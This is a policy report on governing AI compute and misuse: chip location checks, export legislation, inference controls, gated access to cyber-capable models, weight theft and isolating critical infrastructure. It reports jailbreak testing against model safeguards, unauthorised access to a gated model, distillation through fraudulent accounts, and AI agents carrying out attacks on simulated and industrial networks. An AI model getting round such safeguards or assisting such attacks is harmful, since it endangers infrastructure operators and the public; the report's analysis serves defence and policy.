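A smuggler could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for the chip, but without the secret key, that computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for a reply. To avoid the delay, the smuggler would need to extract the key from the chip. The scheme's security therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), stresses that owners may have strong motives to attack it.

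Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system with several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and argues that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. Its preferred system would combine these checks with a few physical inspections to follow up leads. One body would track each chip's intended location, even after resale, and an independent organisation would run the servers.

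A location check also doesn't establish who uses a chip or for what, which IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes from verifying where the chip is. A chip that replies promptly from Kuala Lumpur may be running workloads for a customer in Beijing or a fraudster in Kuala Lumpur.

#### Tests and Nvidia's software

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the delay method of checking location on Nvidia H100s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own optional location software for customers, based partly on signal delay. The software could help an honest data centre keep track of its stock, but a smuggler would not install it.

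Nvidia has been less forthcoming about a compulsory system. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but the H100 demonstrations make Foster's account plausible.

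US authorities have also used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in selected chip shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they only cover shipments that already look suspicious.

#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the original bill required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

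The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce could choose signal checks, but it could also accept periodic inspections, and Newsroom America lists company attestations as another option. A front company would probably sign a false attestation. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive or borrow some to show them. The objection seems right. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one $120 million order because it was so large, and Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

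The act is close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. The negotiated text, released on 8 December 2026, includes it and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text the next day, before final votes in both chambers. If the act passes, its effect will depend heavily on which mechanism Commerce chooses.

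### Limits inside the chip

Proposals for technical limits often treat very different mechanisms as if they were equally ready. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts twenty mechanisms by readiness. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that need research are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. These are the five most relevant here:

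| Mechanism | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Servers time the chip's signed replies | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | A thief could extract the key |
| Attestation of workloads | The chip signs a statement about the code it ran | Near-term using existing commercial features; needs research to withstand a determined cheat | Hard to extend to thousands of chips |
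| Metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research | The count does not show their purpose |
| Networking caps | The chip exchanges data slowly with chips outside an approved group | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size | Distributed training |
| Remote disabling | The chip slows or stops unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research; politically speculative | Gives one authority great power |

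Metering would take up little space on the chip. One design adds 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million in total, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip fails when the allowance runs out. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but engineers built these for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

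Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. A project that began in early 2027 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and 2035. Such a requirement is enforceable because few companies manufacture the chips, and by then there may be more of them.

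Networking caps look like the weakest of the five. One proposal limits traffic outside an approved group of chips to 1 gigabyte per second, which is 80 times the speed of the 100-megabit-per-second connections in Rahman's simulations of distributed training. A stricter cap would also hinder weather forecasting and other scientific computing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include such caps in the "Compute Pause Button" they propose for halting large training runs (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025), but they doubt the caps will remain useful.

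Remote disabling would be the most powerful of these controls, because it could still work after a smuggler has the chip. In one version, a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but it is much harder to build a lock that withstands an owner who can take the chip apart.

How hard a chip's protections are to defeat depends on who owns it. According to Ansari, companies would mostly look for flaws in the software, well-funded criminals might measure a chip's power use to work out its secret key, and states can open a chip and edit its circuits. Even a state would struggle to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A sensible goal, then, is to make tampering take more effort than it is worth and leave damage that an inspector can see.

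### What inspectors could learn about a workload

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, but they also need to know what the chips are doing. In tests with cooperative users, software recognised AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

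*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI work, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Some use the chips' own security features, others use separate equipment, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Among the techniques it analyses are:

- certificates in which the chips vouch for the work they did
- taps that record the traffic between chips
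- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, to account for all the computing done
- partial re-execution, in which inspectors repeat a sample of the work

In partial re-execution, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals during training. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If 5% of the intervals were misreported, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). In a long run, those checks would repeat only a small part of the training. Inspectors could do this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, which would protect the developer's secrets.

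Repeating the declared work does not show whether a developer also ran something else. The developer could give the inspectors an honest record of one training run while using spare time on the chips for another. The power sensors help detect the hidden run because the chips would use more electricity than the declared work needs.

Inspectors could in principle use these methods to confirm how much compute a run used, that the developer ran a particular safety test, or that a biological model's training data excluded dangerous viruses. Checking the training data would address the problem with Evo, where the data mattered far more than the number of operations. Inspectors would learn much less about misuse by customers. They might confirm that a provider runs its safety filter on every request, but a request that gets past the filter would look like any other. The methods also work only if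 inspectors know the data centre exists.

### Objections

The security objection is that any new mechanism gives attackers something to exploit. Chips that obey a remote shutdown command would be an attractive target, since anyone who stole the signing key could disable data centres across the world. Supporters of location checks can reasonably reply that a chip only has to sign a random number, so the system needs no power to stop the chip or read its data, though even these checks add software that may contain flaws. That reply does not apply to remote shutdown. Some researchers would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

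Foreign customers may also stop trusting American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and friendlier governments may not want Washington to be able to switch off their data centres either. An independent operator, as CSET suggests, would reduce the problem. Location checks might help honest buyers, because a data centre in Malaysia that could prove it still had its chips would have a better case for buying more.

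Like Egan and Heim, Patel and colleagues would let Chinese companies keep renting chips outside China, which lets the US government cut off access without building an off switch into every chip. But this only works for customers who choose to rent, and the November 2026 rule moved policy away from this approach.

New requirements also do nothing about most chips already sold. Some, such as the H100, have security features that could let them join a location system through a software update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The usual reply, that untracked chips matter less each year as they wear out and fall behind, is persuasive if the aim is to keep a rival from training the best models, but much less so if the aim is to prevent misuse, because an old H100 can still run a fraudster's open-weight model.

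Finally, a country can make its own chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has finished a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. American export rules, location checks and licences would not apply to those chips, and strict controls may encourage China to make more of them. Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese chips remain scarcer and less capable, and that China's chipmakers still depend on foreign suppliers. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Chinese buyers also pay up to double for smuggled Nvidia chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic ones were as good and as easy to get. But the defenders'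 argument holds only while Chinese chips lag behind, and the CSIS analysis concludes that export controls can at best slow China's efforts.

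## Misuse that needs little computing power

Export controls, cluster registers and customer checks mainly affect people who want a lot of chips. But once someone else has trained a capable model, a person can misuse it with very few chips. They can open an account with a company that hosts the model, download it if its weights are open, or obtain stolen weights.

| Route | Hardware the user needs | Who can still stop the user |
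|---|---|---|
| Account with a hosted model | Any computer with an internet connection | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
| Open-weight model | A laptop for a small model, one to three servers for a very large one | A cloud provider, if the user rents the servers |
| Stolen weights | About the same as for an open-weight model of equal size | A cloud provider, if the thief rents the servers |

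### The hardware for one large model

Memory usually decides how many chips a model needs, because all the weights have to be loaded even if the model uses only a few of them for each token. The memory in bytes is:

M = N × b / 8

Here N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits that each one takes up. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that comes to:

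10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640, which leaves 140 for the text the model is working on. At $2 per chip-hour, the server rents for about $11,500 a month. At 8 bits per parameter, the same model would need 13 chips, which in practice means two servers. A model with 3 trillion parameters would fit on three servers at 4 bits.

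Running a model on this server takes far fewer operations than training one. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. If the server produced 2,000 tokens a second (a rough assumption), it would generate about 5 billion tokens in a month, enough for 17 million short emails. This would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. The server has about 1% of the processing power that a Chinese company may rent before its supplier needs a licence.

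Small models don't need a server. In November 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 14 gigabytes.

Some misuse, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws, does require more inference. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to the first 50 or so organisations that used its Mythos Preview model for this kind of work, or around $2 million each. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and so less inference than defenders, who have to find as many as they can.

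### Misuse through ordinary accounts

AI companies' own threat reports show how much harm a user can do with an account. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules.

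These figures leave out any misuse the companies failed to detect, and each company decides what to publish. Still, the companies could see these users' requests, close their accounts and warn the victims, which nobody could have done if the attackers had run a model on their own server.

Companies also restrict access by region. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused any company that is more than half owned from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. These rules are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a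 busy customer, so a company has to compare many accounts to notice a campaign like this.

Nationality is even harder to check. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and to comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which users were American. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

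### Gated access to the strongest models

Gated access reserves a model or its most dangerous abilities for vetted users, which goes further than a rule about who may open an account. The best-known example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix their software before other developers released models with similar skills.

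The access restrictions failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Every organisation with access brings its own staff and contractors, so access becomes harder to control as the programme grows. But the group did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

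#### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to vetted organisations. The two differ mostly in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

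Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for getting round safeguards. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such methods completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch their users first.

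Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated on 2 June that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic considered its own safeguards good enough. The evidence above is strong for a new safeguard, but it came from tests lasting weeks, and determined attackers have much longer.

Anthropic kept the arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most of its applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Ordinary users seem to lose little, since Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. People who work in biology or security lose much more because the classifiers intercept requests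 in those fields, though Anthropic says an earlier update to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false alarms.

Security workers can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
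| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team access must prove that it does this work, for example with an accreditation, and attest that it checks its employees' backgrounds. The US government helps review Specialized applications. Anthropic also requires most members to let it keep their data for monitoring, so that it can investigate if an approved user turns out to be dishonest or loses control of an account. This vetting goes well beyond the identity checks that governments have proposed for people who rent chips, because it covers what applicants do as well as who they are.

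#### OpenAI's wider gate

OpenAI chose to vet many more people. In April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Approved members get fewer refusals from the classifiers.

In August the company added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a more permissive model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each version answered in testing:

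| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Daybreak Blue removes the cybersecurity guardrails around the model but makes almost no difference to these requests, probably because the model's own training still makes it refuse. A defender who needs to test whether a flaw is exploitable therefore gains very little from the lower tier.

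OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI then released Astra widely in September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both companies have reached a similar compromise, releasing a version with safeguards to the public and a less restricted one to people they trust.

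### What gating costs defenders

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so restricting access to keep out attackers also keeps out many defenders. By June 2026, about 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing or were about to, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely to get through the vetting than a large bank, and may have weaker defences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds that the two companies now help decide which security firms get the best tools, which gives them a lot of power over an industry they also sell to.

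How much defenders lose depends on whether they could act on what the model finds. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By early June, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of all severities and fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of the reports were recent, so the share fixed should rise. But volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle would gain little from a better tool for finding flaws.

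If a company that repairs its own software had to wait six months for access to a model like Mythos Preview, hundreds of flaws could stay open in the meantime. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, restricting access to the model offers little protection and deprives defenders of little. Mozilla's results suggest that the model was a real advance, as does the British institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But Anthropic selected the results it reported,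 and outsiders cannot check most of its figures.

Restricting access to a model still seems justified for the first months after a large advance in hacking ability, when a few hundred organisations can repair software that billions of people use. The case weakens once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, because the restrictions then mostly stop honest people. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

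### Open weights and the Kimi test

The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how long gating can work. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months. Any single figure is approximate, because the lag varies by ability and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. An open model that trails on general benchmarks could still be good enough to attack a poorly defended company.

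Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one general index in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The model is a useful test of whether a developer can publish a model's weights and still keep its most dangerous skills from criminals. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company's previous model had scored 33%.

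The filtering cut the rise in score from one model to the next by about a sixth, from 57.5 percentage points to 48. It doubled the model's failure rate, which might matter in an attack with many steps, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still gets a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill probably comes from writing and understanding ordinary code, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the model for programmers.

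Filtering may work better for biology, where a dangerous task can depend on specific knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

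Filtering training data is therefore worth doing for any model whose weights the developer will publish, since it is one of the few safeguards that remain in place after release. In cybersecurity, it cannot replace access controls. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and cannot withdraw them if the remaining 81% turns out to be too much.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use it like an open-weight model. The classifiers that distinguish Fable from Mythos are separate from the model itself, so a thief could run the model without them, and could also train away its refusals. The developer would have no account to close and no record of the thief's prompts. The thief could also sell copies to other criminals or give them away.

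At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. Developers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about three months, giving the security team more time to notice it.

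Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
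| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Companies' public claims mostly go no higher than about the third level. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new, stronger protections should stop most attackers who do not work for a state, but it excluded sophisticated insiders. That is slightly weaker than RAND's third level, which covers insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended only the second level for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and the third or fourth for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Both statements predate Mythos. RAND thought companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from governments to do so.

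A developer needs roughly the third level of security to prevent misuse by ordinary criminals. That level is too low if a state wants the weights. A state that stole them might use them itself, pass them to a gang it tolerates, or lose them to another thief. Vetting 75 penetration testers at a security firm does little good if a foreign intelligence service can steal the whole model.

### Controls on running a model

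Ansari rates how realistically a government could require each of twenty controls on inference, which monitor, verify or restrict the use of a finished model. Ansari finds that fifteen already have some basis in commercial products. Providers already count each customer's tokens, link requests to an account, limit how many requests it may send, filter outputs, restrict what tools the model can use, and suspend users who break the rules. Two of the twenty need a few years of engineering, including running the model in sealed hardware that can prove which model produced an answer. Mathematical proofs that would do the same without special hardware need much more research, because they are far too slow for a frontier model.

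A commercial product is not necessarily a good defence. Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against different kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Customer with few resources | 13 |
| Customer with moderate resources | 6 |
| Customer with the resources of a state | 3 |
| State that runs the model on its own hardware | 0 |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms and agreed on five, but did not check the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against attackers. The pattern is still believable, because nearly all the mechanisms depend on the company that runs the model, and a state with its own servers has no reason to cooperate.

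Retraining an open-weight model does not remove the filters, rate limits or account bans that a hosting company applies from outside the model. A government could therefore require cloud companies that host open-weight models to apply the same outside controls as developers of closed models. This would catch some careless criminals, but others could avoid the controls by renting bare servers or buying their own.

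The main objection to stronger controls on hosted models is privacy. To detect an attack spread over many requests, a company has to keep what its customers write, and Ansari compares a legal duty to monitor every query to surveillance of communications. Many businesses have paid for contracts under which the provider stores nothing. Anthropic decided in June 2026 to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, and acknowledged that it would lose customers as a result. It is now developing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. That would be a sensible compromise for a bank or hospital, but a customer who misused the model would hold some of the evidence.

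## Disconnecting essential services from other networks

A water company can decide whether outsiders can reach its pumps over a network, even though it can't control which AI model an attacker uses. Keeping control systems separate from other networks can therefore still work when export controls, customer checks and gated access have all failed.

In November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). The centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It blamed the rise on widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so familiar defences should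 still help the operators who have them.

### Six terms for keeping networks apart

Suppose a waterworks has an office network for email and billing, and a control network for its pumps and valves. Its engineers could keep the two apart in several ways, which people often confuse:

| Term | What it means at the waterworks | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The company divides its networks into zones and restricts traffic between them, often through settings on shared equipment | Whatever the settings allow |
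| Physical separation | The control network has its own switches, routers and servers | Traffic over any link the company chooses to keep |
| Isolation | Staff cut the remaining links and the pumps keep running | Nothing over the network, for as long as it lasts |
| Air gap | The control network has no link to any other network | Only what people carry in, for example on a USB stick |
| Data diode | A device passes data in one direction only | Pump readings can go out, but no commands can come in |
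| Cross-domain solution | A gateway inspects data and passes only approved kinds | Approved data, in one or both directions |

Segmentation varies the most in strength. A common form is the virtual local area network, which makes one physical switch behave like several. It is cheap, but an attacker who takes over the switch can change the settings. A data diode is much harder to defeat because its protection is physical. One side may have only a light transmitter and the other only a receiver, so data cannot travel back. But much ordinary software waits for a reply confirming that its data has arrived, and a badly installed diode can break the connection it was supposed to protect.

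Separation is built permanently into a company's networks, while isolation is a step its staff take in an emergency. A company with separate networks may never need to isolate them, and one without them may be unable to. For example, if pump operators log in through a server in the office, cutting the office link locks them out.

### AI-assisted attacks on industrial systems

Attackers already use AI against industrial equipment. In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and three other US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. The main targets were in manufacturing,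 energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

The agencies think the attackers are probably studying particular sites and testing their tools so that they can cause disruption later, but the advisory reports no damage. The agencies consider AI important because it greatly reduces the skill and time that such scripts require. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). The advisory does not name a culprit for the Siemens campaign.

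#### The Frenos study

Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, measured how well AI models can plan attacks on such systems (described in Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

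| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, so the best models produced about 227 working plans each and the strongest US open-weight model produced 13. Frenos did not name the models, so the spread is hard to explain, though some may have refused more often. Frenos sells security testing and benefits from alarming results, but the fairly simple setup it gave the models probably limited their performance.

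The 36.2% may matter more than the 90%, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and an attacker whose first plan fails can ask the model for another.

Carrying out an attack takes more than planning it. The models were given information about the targets, whereas a real attacker has to get in, find out how the plant differs from the description, avoid detection, and understand the physical process well enough to disrupt it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats knowledge of the physical process as the main barrier. The security firm Kaspersky is concerned that this barrier will weaken because industrial companies are describing their technical problems to public models. Even a failed attack could interrupt a service, since, as Sabin points out, industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic.

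#### Tests on simulated networks

Other researchers have let models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The results below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

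| Range | Simulated target | Result | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs | No active defences, and the model started with access |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs | The same |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | No defenders watching, and a setup error that gave the model a head start |

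In Cooling Tower, the most relevant range here, earlier models had failed on the office-network steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder. This suggests that the boundary between the two networks is a good place to put a barrier, though it doesn't show how easy the control system was to attack, since those models never reached it.

Zero Energy is a better test of general hacking ability because AISI did not plant a route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the next generation succeeded every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

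The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute. At the price used earlier, that would rent an H100 for about 25 hours, far too little to trigger any compute threshold or customer check. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's comparison of seven earlier models, found that performance rose with inference compute, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker who fails with a small budget may therefore succeed with a larger one.

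The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a compromised point at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a further test, in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

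The results are evidence that operators of connected systems may have very little time to react. Because all these models had a network path to their targets, the results provide no evidence that a model can reach a disconnected system.

Isolation also makes AI less useful to an attacker who has already got in. A frontier model normally runs in a distant data centre and directs an attack by exchanging messages with software on the victim's network. If the operator cuts the connection, that software can only follow the instructions it already has. An attacker could try to install a small model locally, but many industrial computers are too old and slow to run one.

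### The CI Fortify guide

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cyber security, and its foreign partners released CI Fortify, a guide to isolating critical infrastructure. Their announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, mentions advanced AI as one reason why attackers are becoming more capable. The guide is advice, and its method has six steps:

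1. **Identify vital systems.** These are the minimum that the service needs. A waterworks needs its pumps and chlorine dosing, but it can manage for a while without billing.
2. **Identify critical customers.** The operator finds out which hospitals, military bases and other utilities depend on it, and sets a target for what they must receive, such as megawatts of power or litres of water a day.
3. **Group systems by trust.** Systems of similar importance and similar exposure to attack go in the same zone.
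4. **Map the connections.** The operator records every link to a vital system, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and mobile or satellite connections. For each one, it notes who owns the link, what it carries and how long the service could do without it.
5. **Build isolation points.** These are places where staff can cut a link. The control network also needs its own equipment, so that it keeps working afterwards.
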